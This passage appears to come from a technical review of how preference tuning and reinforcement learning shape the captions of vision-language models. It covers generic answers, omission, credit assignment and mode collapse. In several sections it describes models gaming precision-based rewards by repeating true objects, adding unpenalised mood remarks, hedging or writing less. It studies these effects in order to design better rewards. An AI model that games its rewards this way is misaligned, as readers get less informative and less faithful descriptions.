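This argument is also a derivation. The nearest measurement comes from image classification, where a model names the main object instead of writing a caption. In *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on naming flowers, foods and pets. Before further training, 39.4% of its answers were correct but generic, such as "dog" for a Samoyed. When they sampled 64 answers per image and kept the best, only 18.7% were generic, and the share at least as specific as the label rose from 39.5% to 74.2%. Some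 of these best answers may have been lucky guesses, because the judge that chose them was given the right answer. Still, the model seems able to give more specific answers than it usually does. Angheben and colleagues suspect that it uses generic names more often because they are more common in its pretraining data, so preference tuning isn't the only possible source of vagueness.

They then trained the model with GRPO on 3,000 bird photographs, using different rewards, and tested it on the flowers, foods and pets. In the table, a "close" answer names a closely related parent category, such as "warbler" for a golden-winged warbler.

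| Reward | At least as specific as the label | Generic | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.5% | 39.4% | 15.4% |
| 1 for specific answers only | 56.8% | 16.2% | 21.5% |
| Also 0.75 for close answers | 67.5% | 10.4% | 16.4% |
| Also 0.5 for generic answers | 64.7% | 17.7% | 12.6% |
| Also 0.25 for declining to answer | 65.3% | 11.5% | 16.5% |
| Depends on the model's best attempt | 69.0% | 10.7% | 15.2% |

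Giving half credit for generic answers raised their share by 7 points and cut wrong answers by 4 points, as expected from the arithmetic. But adding a small credit for declining to answer reversed both changes, even though the credit for generic answers stayed the same, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

The reward in the bottom row is given only to answers at least as specific as the best of the ten sampled for that image. The model has to name the breed if one of those ten did, but can still get the reward for "dog" if none did. All of the rewards score specific answers higher than generic ones. A standard hallucination metric scores both the same, so these results probably understate how strongly caption training pushes models towards "dog".

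### Claims that can hardly be wrong

If a reward depends on precision, a model can also raise its score with claims that are almost certain to be true. Suppose 8 of a caption's 10 object mentions are true. Mentioning one of the real objects again raises precision from 80% to 82% without adding information. CHAIR-DPO chooses between captions by their share of false mentions, so its training may favour such repetition. This can't fully explain the repetitive captions that Lee observed, because RLAIF-V uses a different score and its captions are also repetitive.

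Comments on mood are just as safe from penalty. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with separate rewards for precision, recall and writing quality. The precision reward normally counts a claim as correct only if a person could point to what it describes. When trained without that rule, the model described three stone blocks as "serene and contemplative" and praised the balance and harmony of their arrangement. Its captions were 83% longer than the base model's. But a language model given only these captions answered 63.5% of questions about the images correctly, compared with 70.0% when given the base model's.

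Text-only models can respond to a precision reward by making more claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that training on factual precision alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points and also increased the number of supported facts. However, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's only 43.5% of the time, apparently because some of the facts were less relevant. A model can state many safe facts when asked about a famous person, but it can identify only a limited number of things in a photograph with near certainty. This could explain why image descriptions lose content more often.

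### One false clause among many true ones

In GRPO, every token of a caption normally gets the same advantage. If one false clause pushes a caption's reward below the group average, training lowers the probability of its true clauses too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*SARGO*, 2026) and Long and colleagues both attribute the loss of correct details to this shared advantage.

Suppose a model samples four captions for a photograph of a woman on a bench. Each caption gets a reward of 0 if it mentions an object that isn't in the photograph, and 1 otherwise.

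| Objects mentioned | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, bench, and a child who isn't there | 0 | −1.73 |
| Woman and bench | 1 | +0.58 |
| Woman | 1 | +0.58 |
| Woman | 1 | +0.58 |

The word "bench" receives −1.73 in one caption and +0.58 in another, so training makes it less probable overall, although the bench is real. This happens because the child appears only in a caption that mentions the bench. If the child also appeared in one of the captions without a bench, the two values for "bench" would cancel out.

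Shared credit should therefore do the most harm to details that tend to occur alongside errors. Those probably include background objects and anything late in a long description, where the base model's claims are less reliable. The harm may be temporary. Training makes the model less likely to add the child after the bench, and once it stops adding the child, mentioning the bench no longer lowers the reward, although by then the model may rarely mention benches.

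If shared credit alone caused the loss, GRPO would reduce coverage whatever the reward measured. Li and colleagues' experiment tests this, because they trained models with ordinary GRPO on a reward that includes coverage. The reward gives less credit for accuracy if a caption names fewer of the objects in the image than the untuned model's caption did. The table shows their results for Qwen3-VL-4B on a set of object-hallucination images and on AMBER. SymMPO, like mDPO and OPA-DPO, trains on preference pairs.

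| | False mentions (CHAIRi) | Recall | AMBER Cover | AMBER descriptions with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 75.7% | 74.2% | 60.8% |
| GRPO, reward includes coverage | 10.3% | 75.3% | 71.5% | 46.4% |
| mDPO | 9.0% | 73.0% | 68.8% | 44.1% |
| OPA-DPO | 8.7% | 71.5% | 66.6% | 38.5% |
| SymMPO | 9.0% | 72.7% | 66.9% | 36.5% |
| SARGO | 5.8% | 75.9% | 76.2% | 36.7% |

GRPO kept recall almost unchanged and lost 2.7 points of Cover, compared with 5.4 to 7.6 points for the methods that train on pairs. On the 8B version of the model, GRPO raised recall from 74.1% to 77.0% and lost only half a point of Cover. Shared credit doesn't force a model to say less if the reward favours keeping coverage. Shared credit may still make learning less efficient, since GRPO did not lower the 4B model's share of false mentions.

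SARGO uses the same reward but divides the credit within each caption. During training, the model computes the probability of each token in its caption twice, once as usual and once with the image's object labels and reference captions in the prompt. A token that becomes more probable with this extra information is more likely to describe something real. SARGO reinforces such tokens more strongly in good captions and penalises them less in bad ones. If "bench" becomes twice as probable and "child" half as probable, and the other tokens' probabilities stay the same, an advantage of −1 becomes −0.5 for "bench" and −2 for "child". The weighting applies only when a caption's overall reward and its accuracy are both above the group's average or both below it. This avoids focusing the penalty on doubtful objects when a caption scored badly because it was too short.

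On the 4B model, adding this weighting to the same reward cut false mentions from 10.3% to 5.8% and raised Cover from 71.5% to 76.2%. So how credit is assigned matters, even though a coverage reward had already prevented most of the loss.

Rewarding coverage doesn't always stop a model from making fewer claims. When Ye and colleagues removed the length control from their method but kept the coverage reward, captions became 38% shorter than the base model's. The captions' DCScore, which combines correctness and completeness, fell from 43.3 to 39.0. An upper limit on length made almost no difference, but requiring captions to be at least half as long as a reference caption stopped the shrinking. They suggest that the model had been avoiding errors by writing less.

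### True claims outside the label list

An automatic reward can check only the objects on its list. COCO's 80 categories include benches and bicycles but not trees or clouds, so a correct mention of a tree earns no reward. If the reward ignores unlisted objects, both b and c are zero for the tree, and whether the model keeps mentioning it depends on the rest of the caption. If the reward treats unlisted objects as false, as some automatic checks do, the model is penalised for every correct mention of one.

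Long and colleagues measured how much of a caption can be checked against COCO's labels. They sampled eight descriptions per training image from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and split each one into clauses, which they call subsentences. On average, a description had 6.3 clauses but mentioned only 2.7 objects that could be checked against the labels, so at least half of its clauses contained nothing that could be rewarded or penalised using them.

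Their answer was a new set of labels, Dense Object Presence and Absence (DOPA), for 5,000 COCO training images. They built it in four steps:

1. They collected the objects that the model mentions in its own descriptions. GPT-5.5 grouped these into a draft list, which people edited down to 160 labels with 894 alternative names.
2. Another vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, judged whether each of the 160 objects was visible in each image, about 800,000 judgments in all.
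3. For labels that caused systematic mistakes, they wrote detailed instructions and ran the judge again. The instructions for chairs and benches, for example, ask about both at once and define each against the other.
4. People checked 30 random images for every label. If they found a mistake, the label went through another round with a new sample until a sample had none.

The result lists 10.75 objects per image on average. It marks each of the 160 objects as present or absent, so a missing label no longer leaves the model's claim in doubt. The labels can verify 5.1 objects per description, nearly twice as many as COCO's. The final check can still miss errors, because a label that is wrong 5% of the time would pass a sample of 30 about one time in five.

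### Rewarding each clause

Long and colleagues combine these labels with a training method called SCAPO, which scores every clause separately and gives the score only to that clause's tokens. With the settings they used, the reward for a clause is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if it names any absent object} \\ -0.1 & \text{if it names no listed object} \\ +1 & \text{if it names a real object for the first time} \\ 0 & \text{if it only repeats real objects} \end{cases}$$

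Each claim gets the score from the first line that applies. "A woman and a child sit on a bench" gets −1 if there is no child, but "a bicycle leans on a tree" in the same caption still gets +1. "The scene is peaceful" gets −0.1, so the model can't raise its score by adding safe remarks.

A true clause adds 1 to the reward and a false one subtracts 1, so a clause about one new object raises the expected reward when the model's confidence in it is above 50%. A second new object in the same clause adds no reward and could turn the +1 into −1, so the reward encourages one new object per clause. The reward also has no separate term for colours, counts or breeds, so "border collie" can't score higher than "dog".

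The comparison methods all started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO used the same DOPA labels as SCAPO but gave each response a single advantage for the whole response. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO that weight long and short answers differently. For DPO, Long and colleagues made preference pairs from the model's own descriptions, with Qwen3.6-27B as the annotator. The table shows the Caption Score, which combines coverage and hallucination.

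| | AMBER | COCO photographs, COCO labels | COCO photographs, dense labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76.5 | 73.2 | 64.2 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 70.0 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 51.4 |
| Dr. GRPO | 68.3 | 65.1 | 47.4 |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 79.6 | 78.7 |

All three methods with shared advantages made the descriptions worse by this measure, with the largest drops on the dense labels. Long and colleagues also counted atomic facts, which are the separate statements that a language model extracts from a description and aren't limited to a list of objects. For detailed descriptions, the base model averaged 41.6 facts, GRPO 31.7 (24% fewer) and DAPO 24.3 (42% fewer), although a larger share of both tuned models' statements were true. SCAPO kept the number of facts at about the base model's level and was also more accurate.

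Tuning against hallucination does not always make descriptions less informative. DPO improved the Caption Score on all three measures, while GRPO, which learned from fresh samples, lowered it. This may be because DPO's training pairs differed in enough ways besides omission, as did the pairs discussed earlier. But DPO's accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions fell from 83.9% to 71.8%, while SCAPO's rose to 87.4%. Part of SCAPO's gain came from having the model write a description before answering, which alone raised the base model's accuracy to 86.9%.

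The training curves help to separate the effect of what the reward measures from the effect of how training distributes it. With a shared reward based only on the hallucination rate, that rate fell to 4% and coverage collapsed. With a shared reward based on the Caption Score, coverage rose, but so did the hallucination rate, to 17%. The F1 threshold predicts the second result. The Caption Score has the same form as F1, and a base score of 64.2 puts the threshold at about 0.32, so on average it rewards the model for mentioning many objects that are more likely absent than present. Scoring individual objects instead of clauses made training unstable, and coverage and hallucination both increased. SCAPO raised coverage steadily and kept hallucination under control.

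To test the labels separately, Long and colleagues trained SCAPO once with COCO's labels and once with their own.

| | Base model | SCAPO, COCO labels | SCAPO, dense labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of COCO objects | 64.3% | 78.8% | 73.7% |
| Coverage of densely labelled objects | 50.5% | 52.0% | 69.6% |
| Hallucination rate, dense labels | 11.8% | 11.6% | 9.4% |
| AMBER Cover | 64.0% | 66.1% | 73.2% |

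With COCO's labels, the model's coverage of the objects COCO lists rose by 14.5 points, but its coverage of the wider set of objects rose by only 1.5. Clause-level credit prevented a collapse but did little to make the model mention objects it wasn't rewarded for naming. Long and colleagues acknowledge that DOPA has the same limit, since objects outside its 160 labels still receive little training signal.

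Changing parts of the reward had smaller effects. On MMHal-Bench, where a language model grades answers for quality and hallucination, SCAPO's hallucination rate was 33.3%. It rose to 37.5% when repeated objects earned full credit, and to 34.4% without the penalty for clauses that name no object. On a second model, Qwen3-VL, SCAPO raised the AMBER Caption Score from 76.0 to 78.8 and the score under dense labels from 67.1 to 73.1. These gains were smaller than on Qwen2.5-VL.

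### One overall score or a list of errors

Label lists can't cover much of what a long caption describes, such as text, lighting and positions. A vision-language model can judge all of these, but a single score for the whole caption doesn't show whether the caption improved by becoming more accurate or by leaving things out. *ClaimDiff-RL* compares such a holistic reward with rewards built from individual claims.

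The two holistic runs and the main claim-level runs started from the same Qwen3-VL-32B model, which had first learned to imitate two million long captions by Gemini 3 Pro. GRPO then trained it on 10,000 images, with eight captions per image and Gemini as the judge. For the holistic reward, Gemini scored each caption from 0 to 10, either with or without a reference caption to compare it with. For the claim-level rewards, Gemini performed three steps:

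1. It listed the differences between the model's caption and a reference caption.
2. It checked each difference against the image. The reference could also be wrong, and a true detail that the reference didn't mention was not an error.
3. It recorded any error on either side, including omissions, and rated its severity from 1 to 3. False claims normally got 3, missing or incomplete details 2, and errors of style 1.

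With E_A for the weighted errors in the model's caption, E_B for those in the reference, D for the number of differences and W for the largest severity weight, the two claim-level rewards are

$$R_{\text{relative}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{E_A - E_B}{2WD} \qquad R_{\text{actor}} = 1 - \frac{E_A}{WD}$$

Suppose the judge finds five differences, and the weights for severity 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1.25 and 1.6. The model's caption contains one false claim and one omission, so E_A is 2.85. The reference contains one omission, so E_B is 1.25. The relative reward is 0.40 and the actor-only reward is 0.64. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward, so the model can't earn the maximum reward with a caption too vague to contradict anything.

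Both holistic rewards quickly reduced hallucinations, but the captions became much shorter and missed more facts, especially when the judge had no reference caption. The actor-only reward also reduced hallucinations, and its captions missed only slightly more facts. With the relative reward, captions stayed longest and missed few facts.

The effects also appeared on Capability, a public captioning benchmark. The table gives F1 scores.

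| | Average | Objects | Counts | Colours | Positions | Camera angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 81.2 | 44.1 | 71.0 | 57.9 | 63.8 |
| Holistic, with reference | 67.9 | 79.8 | 37.0 | 70.7 | 57.2 | 66.3 |
| Holistic, no reference | 65.8 | 74.8 | 31.1 | 67.8 | 55.6 | 67.3 |
| Claim-level, actor-only | 69.3 | 79.5 | 45.6 | 72.1 | 59.0 | 65.5 |
| Claim-level, relative | 71.5 | 82.8 | 49.8 | 71.7 | 64.2 | 67.0 |

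The score for counts fell most under the holistic rewards. It was already low before this training, so counts were probably among the claims the model was least sure of. When errors are penalised more than omissions, such claims are the first to lower the model's expected reward. The score for camera angle improved under every reward.

The models still seem able to recognise what they left out. Their average score on five benchmarks of questions about images rose from 58.2 before reinforcement learning to 61.3 with one holistic reward and 60.1 with the other, even as their captions got worse.

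The holistic judge had instructions to consider coverage, but also to "Penalize hallucination more than omission" and not to reward length. Some of the shortening may therefore come from those instructions rather than from using a single score. The claim-level judge also treated false claims as more serious than omissions, but it had to list and count each omission.

Those counts allow a developer to adjust the balance. Leaving out a real detail now has a cost, which works like a gain for stating it. If omissions have severity 2 and false claims have severity 3, a detail that the reference mentions is worth including when

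$$p > \frac{w_3}{w_2 + w_3}$$

The table shows these derived thresholds alongside the results of using different weights in the relative reward. Hallucinations and missing facts are averages per caption on 160 images with human-written references.

| Weights for severity 1, 2 and 3 | Derived threshold | Hallucinations | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 0.56 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
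| 1, 1.5, 2 | 0.57 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

As the threshold rises, hallucinations fall and omissions increase. Moving from equal weights to the strongest ones removed two hallucinations for each additional missing fact. The derivation correctly predicts the direction of these changes but not their size, since the last step barely moves the threshold but still has a clear effect. The best balance depends on how much a reader minds each kind of error.

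### Hedges, and omissions that judges miss

A model can also avoid errors by hedging. If it is 60% sure that a dog is a border collie and 25% sure that it is a spaniel, "a border collie or a spaniel" is 85% likely to be true. That is above caption A's precision threshold of 0.8, but naming either breed alone would fall below it.

Besides counting hedges as errors, *ClaimDiff-RL* lowers the reward of captions with too many phrases such as "possibly" or "looks like". A caption may use one per 90 words without penalty, and each additional one cuts the reward by about 10%. Hedges made up 0.89% of the words in captions with this penalty and 1.75% without it. Hallucinations and missing facts hardly changed, so the penalty mainly affected how definite the captions were.

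Omissions are also harder to judge than false claims, because a judge can't just compare a sentence with the image. It first has to decide what the caption should have mentioned. Gemini and GPT-5.2 both counted errors in 480 captions, and their counts had a rank correlation of 0.54 for hallucinations but only 0.33 for missing facts. Three human experts checked about 300 of Gemini's judgments and agreed with 87% of them, so its averages are more trustworthy than its judgment of any one caption.

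A reference caption helps a judge find both hallucinations and omissions, but it helps slightly more with omissions. When Gemini evaluated the same captions without the human references, it found 36% fewer hallucinations and 45% fewer missing facts. Omissions that the judge overlooks go unpenalised, which gives the model more reason to leave things out. Suppose false claims and omissions are meant to carry the same penalty, but the judge catches every false claim and only half of the omissions. The model then has to be more than 67% confident in a claim, rather than 50%, for including it to improve the expected reward. This may be why captions lost the most detail under the holistic reward that used no reference caption.

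## Does preference tuning also make descriptions more alike?

Preference tuning probably makes a model's captions for the same image more alike, but most of the evidence comes from text-only models. A search found no studies that measured the diversity of a vision-language model's captions before and after DPO or GRPO. The theory applies to any model that writes text, and it predicts that a small difference in reward, or a slight preference for familiar wording, can move most of the probability to a few captions.

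### From a small reward gap to a single caption

The optimum that DPO shares with KL-penalised reinforcement learning reweights the base model's captions in proportion to exp(reward/β). GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this to compare any two answers:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

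GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common setting for β. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.1 between two otherwise equally probable answers makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. This concentration on one or a few answers is usually called "mode collapse."

Suppose a model can give three true captions for the photograph of the border collie. It produces the one that starts with the dog 50% of the time, the one that starts with the woman 30% of the time, and the one that starts with the light on the grass 20% of the time. A scorer rates the light caption 0.1 higher than the other two. The last column shows how often two sampled captions would be the same.

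| | Dog first | Woman first | Light first | Two samples match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| β = 0.5 | 48% | 29% | 23% | 37% |
| β = 0.1 | 37% | 22% | 40% | 35% |
| β = 0.02 | 1.6% | 1.0% | 97.4% | 95% |

In this example, mild tuning makes the captions slightly more varied because it makes the rarest one more probable. The dog and light captions become equally probable when β equals the reward gap divided by the log of their base ratio, which is 0.1/ln(2.5), or about 0.11. With a much weaker penalty, the model almost always writes the light caption. If the dog caption had received the extra 0.1 reward instead, even mild tuning would have reduced diversity.

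Training worked as it should in this example, and the light caption may even be a little better, as its score implies. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that this kind of collapse is the correct solution to the problem the developer set, so more computing power or a better optimiser would not prevent it.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict this with a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. But the proof shows only that the optimum gives some probability to every option the base model could produce, and that probability can be far too small to matter. With β at 0.001, the dog caption would keep a probability of about 10⁻⁴³, so in practice it would never appear.

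When the three captions score exactly the same, the exponential factors cancel and the captions keep their 50:30:20 ratio at any strength of the KL penalty. Without the penalty, training has no reason to keep that ratio. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, point out that putting all the probability on one of several equally good answers is then as good a solution as any other. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards a single answer to the goal of maximising average reward. The KL penalty only counteracts that pressure.

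How a model learns from its good answers can also affect how varied its outputs are. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, simulated a choice among 100 actions with two equally rewarded regions. GRPO with any KL penalty kept both regions. Self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer, collapsed onto the region the model already slightly favoured. The copy gives the highest probability to answers that resemble the one it saw, which is usually a common one. SARGO, which weights tokens by how much more probable they become with reference captions in the prompt, might favour captions that resemble the references for a similar reason.

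### Familiar wording as a tie-breaker

Exact ties may be rare if people do the scoring. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They draw on psychological research in which people found text more truthful and better when it was easy to process or fitted what they already expected. They model the reward as true quality plus a term for how probable the text already was, leaving aside noise:

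$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Putting this reward into the optimum raises the base model's probabilities to a power:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If raters have any preference for familiar text, α is positive and the power is above 1. Suppose the three collie captions are equally good, so the last factor cancels. If α equals β, the power is 2. Squaring 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Two samples now match 50% of the time instead of 38%. If the penalty is a quarter as strong, the power is 5 and the dog caption gets 92% of the probability. A bias too weak to outweigh a real difference in quality can still make one of several equally good captions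 much more likely than the others.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a text-only dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. The test had three steps:

1. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating.
2. They computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two pretrained models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5.
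3. They fitted a model that predicts which answer in a pair got the higher helpfulness rating from the difference in log-probability.

The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, both far from zero. When the difference in log-probability rose by one standard deviation, the odds that raters found the more familiar answer more helpful rose by 42% to 47%. A similar analysis of 28,283 pairs, which adjusted for differences in correctness instead of removing them, gave slightly smaller estimates.

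Another test used 2,500 answer pairs from each of four preference datasets. Five pretrained models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. Agreement was weakest for human judgments of summaries. It was 57.5% to 60.2% for a dataset labelled by GPT-4, so using AI raters may not avoid the bias.

This second test is weaker evidence because it doesn't control for quality, and good answers may be more probable than bad ones. The HelpSteer test controls for correctness, but equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and raters may have rewarded those qualities instead of familiarity.

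The size of the effect on captions is also uncertain, because the formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, while the HelpSteer test used the average per token. If raters respond to the average, the power for a caption of n tokens is 1 + α/(nβ). With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, that is 1.57 for a caption of 10 tokens but only 1.06 for one of 100. Typicality bias might therefore make short captions more alike to a much greater degree than long descriptions.

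The bias toward familiar phrasing also depends on the source of the preferences. CHAIR-DPO should not inherit it from its labels, because they come from a metric that counts false objects and does not score phrasing. Human corrections of the kind used for RLHF-V leave little room for it, because both answers keep most of the original text. The bias is more likely to affect pairs in which a person or a model ranks two separately written descriptions. The familiar description of a dog with a frisbee is probably also vague, so favoring familiar descriptions could reduce distinctiveness as well as diversity.

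### Where text models lose their variety

In experiments on text models, variety falls during post-training, but preference tuning isn't always the main cause. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed Olmo 3, a family of open 7-billion-parameter language models, through each stage of training. The study had the models write 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, then used an embedding model to measure how much the answers differed in meaning.

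The Think and Instruct versions went through supervised tuning on example answers, then DPO, then a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. Think learned from the reasoning of two other models. Instruct started from Think's supervised version, then learned from a broader mix of examples. RL-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table shows changes as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

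| | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised tuning removed more diversity than any other stage in both versions that went through it. DPO then removed about 11% of the remaining diversity in Think and 37% in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues link this difference to the training data, because Think's narrow examples had already left little diversity for DPO to remove. Vision-language models usually also go through supervised tuning, so comparing a finished captioner with its pretrained language model would overstate preference tuning's effect.

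Reinforcement learning alone reduced diversity only slightly on average, even without a penalty. This is consistent with the theory, which describes where training would end up if it ran to the optimum. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers rarely train that long, so models tend to stay near their starting point. The effect also varied widely between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Instruct lost 37% of the pretrained model's diversity during reinforcement learning.

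Some of the lost variety was mistakes, as it had been for the older captioners. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so the correct answers had also become more alike. On a set of programming problems, only 38% remained. If preference tuning removes a different hallucination from each caption, the captions also become more alike, but readers lose no accurate information.

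Varied wording can make it hard to notice that outputs have become more alike in meaning. On a creative-writing task, vocabulary diversity rose from 0.23 for the pretrained model to 0.80 for Think, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished models' stories beat the pretrained model's in more than 97% of comparisons, so a developer who looked only at quality would have seen a clear improvement. Similarly, a captioner could find many ways to say that a dog is catching a frisbee but never start with the woman.

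Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, also found that supervised tuning reduces the variety of text models' output, and that the models' stories became less varied with more tuning examples. Among released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, larger pretrained models produced more varied output than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models produced less varied output. The researchers suggest that larger models fit the narrow tuning data more closely. If captioners behave the same way, larger ones may lose more variety than results from 7-billion-parameter models indicate.

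Lanchantin and colleagues isolated the effect of DPO more directly. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent people, it used the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. Further DPO reduced diversity, especially when the model generated new training answers as it went. In that setting, a less diverse model also produces less diverse training data, which can reduce its diversity further. Repetition is also a problem for GRPO, because a model that samples the same caption for every member of a group gets equal rewards and learns nothing from that image.

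### Can a different penalty or prompt restore it?

Researchers disagree about how much the form of the KL penalty contributes to the loss of variety. The usual "reverse" form averages over the tuned model's answers. The "forward" form averages over the base model's answers, so it heavily penalises the tuned model for no longer producing answers the base model often gave. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained text models on mathematics and database queries. Models trained with the reverse form or with no penalty could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. Training with the forward form preserved several styles of solution, compared with one under the reverse form.

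GX-Chen and colleagues found that either form can produce varied or collapsed outputs, depending mainly on the strength of the penalty and the size of the reward gaps. The two results are compatible because GX-Chen and colleagues describe the optimum, while Li and colleagues compare actual training runs. Li and colleagues' method repeatedly rehearsed the base model's own answers to problems that model had already mastered, which may preserve variety in practice even if the optimum doesn't guarantee it.

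GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. Their method, MARA, gives every answer above a quality threshold a bonus that exactly offsets its lower base probability. With β at 0.1, the woman caption would get 0.051 more than the dog caption, and the light caption 0.092 more than the dog caption, which would make all three equally probable. Lanchantin and colleagues' method, DivPO, changes the preference pairs. It uses the rarest good answer as the chosen one and the most common poor answer as the rejected one. When models were asked to invent people, DivPO raised diversity by up to 45.6% compared with DPO. GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language models and models that design molecules, while Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO on text.

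The tuned model also retains some variety, which prompting can bring out. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with their probabilities, instead of one answer at a time, diversity in creative writing increased by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. This recovered about two thirds of the pretrained model's diversity. But prompting may work less well after heavy tuning. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained text models towards one side of disagreements about cultural values. With more training or a weaker penalty, the models became worse at taking the other side even when prompted to do so. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely, is not a reliable substitute for prompting. Quality dropped sharply when Lanchantin and colleagues tried it.

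### Models that vary too much

A model's answers can be too varied as well as too alike. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, divided how often two answers from a model match by how often two answers from people match. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, a ratio above 1 means it repeats itself too much, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

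Before further tuning, three of four text models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as survey respondents did. On programming problems, the models' programs were 0.74 to 1.64 times as similar in structure as people's programs, so some models were more varied than people. Supervised tuning on enough human answers brought both the repetitive and the overly varied models closer to the human level. With limited data, tuning could leave a model either more repetitive or more varied than people.

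These results concern supervised tuning, which trains a model to match a distribution of human answers. Preference tuning has no such target, so more data would not necessarily restore variety to a collapsed model. Skobelev and colleagues draw this distinction too, and note that the effects of reward gaps and typicality bias persist however large the preference dataset is.

Their ratio is still a useful standard for captions. Some of the variety in captions from older models trained by imitation came from wrong words, so a tuned model whose captions become less varied than those may have moved closer to how people describe images.

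### What is known about image captions

The clearest direct evidence on captions still comes from the CIDEr experiments, in which reward training made ten sampled captions almost identical. That training had no KL penalty, and its reward favoured an average of the human captions, so current methods probably have a weaker effect.

*RePIC* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a newer vision-language model to write personalised captions, then compared the tuned model's ordinary captions with the original's. The tuned model's captions were more faithful with general prompts, but the two models did about equally well when prompts asked for detail. *RePIC* concludes that training made good captions more frequent without making the model capable of better ones. This is the effect expected from reweighting, but the comparison is qualitative, uses only a few examples, and doesn't measure how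 much the captions varied.

The one before-and-after measurement of distinctiveness is for video. *Captioning for Text-Video Retrieval via Dual-Group Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tuned a captioner on preference pairs chosen for how well the captions worked in retrieval. After tuning, searching for captions by video ranked the right caption first slightly more often, by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 percentage points on three datasets. DPO can make captions more distinctive when the pairs reward it. This is little evidence about the effect of pairs chosen to reduce hallucination, which don't directly reward telling similar images apart.

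Training for distinctiveness also worked better than CIDEr training in an older type of captioner. *Group-based Distinctive Image Captioning with Memory Difference Encoding and Attention* (2025) asked twenty people to pick from a set of similar images the one that a caption described. They were right 69.5% of the time with captions from a model built to describe what sets an image apart, and 61.9% of the time with captions from a model trained by SCST.

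Standard benchmarks can't show whether preference tuning makes descriptions more alike, because they score one caption at a time. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that collapsed outputs can each score well, so the problem appears only when someone compares many of them. Lee's comparison of four tuned models can't answer the question either, because it used greedy decoding. Sampling ten captions per image from those public models and their shared base model would be a simple first test.

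### Losing diversity without losing coverage

A model can lose either diversity or coverage and keep the other. Suppose a photograph contains a collie, a frisbee, a woman and a bench. The table compares four ways of describing it, with new random choices for each caption.

| Objects named in each caption | Coverage of one caption | Coverage of ten captions together | Two captions name the same objects |
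|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 50% | 99.9% | 17% |
| Always the collie and the frisbee | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Always all four | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One at random | 25% | 94% | 25% |

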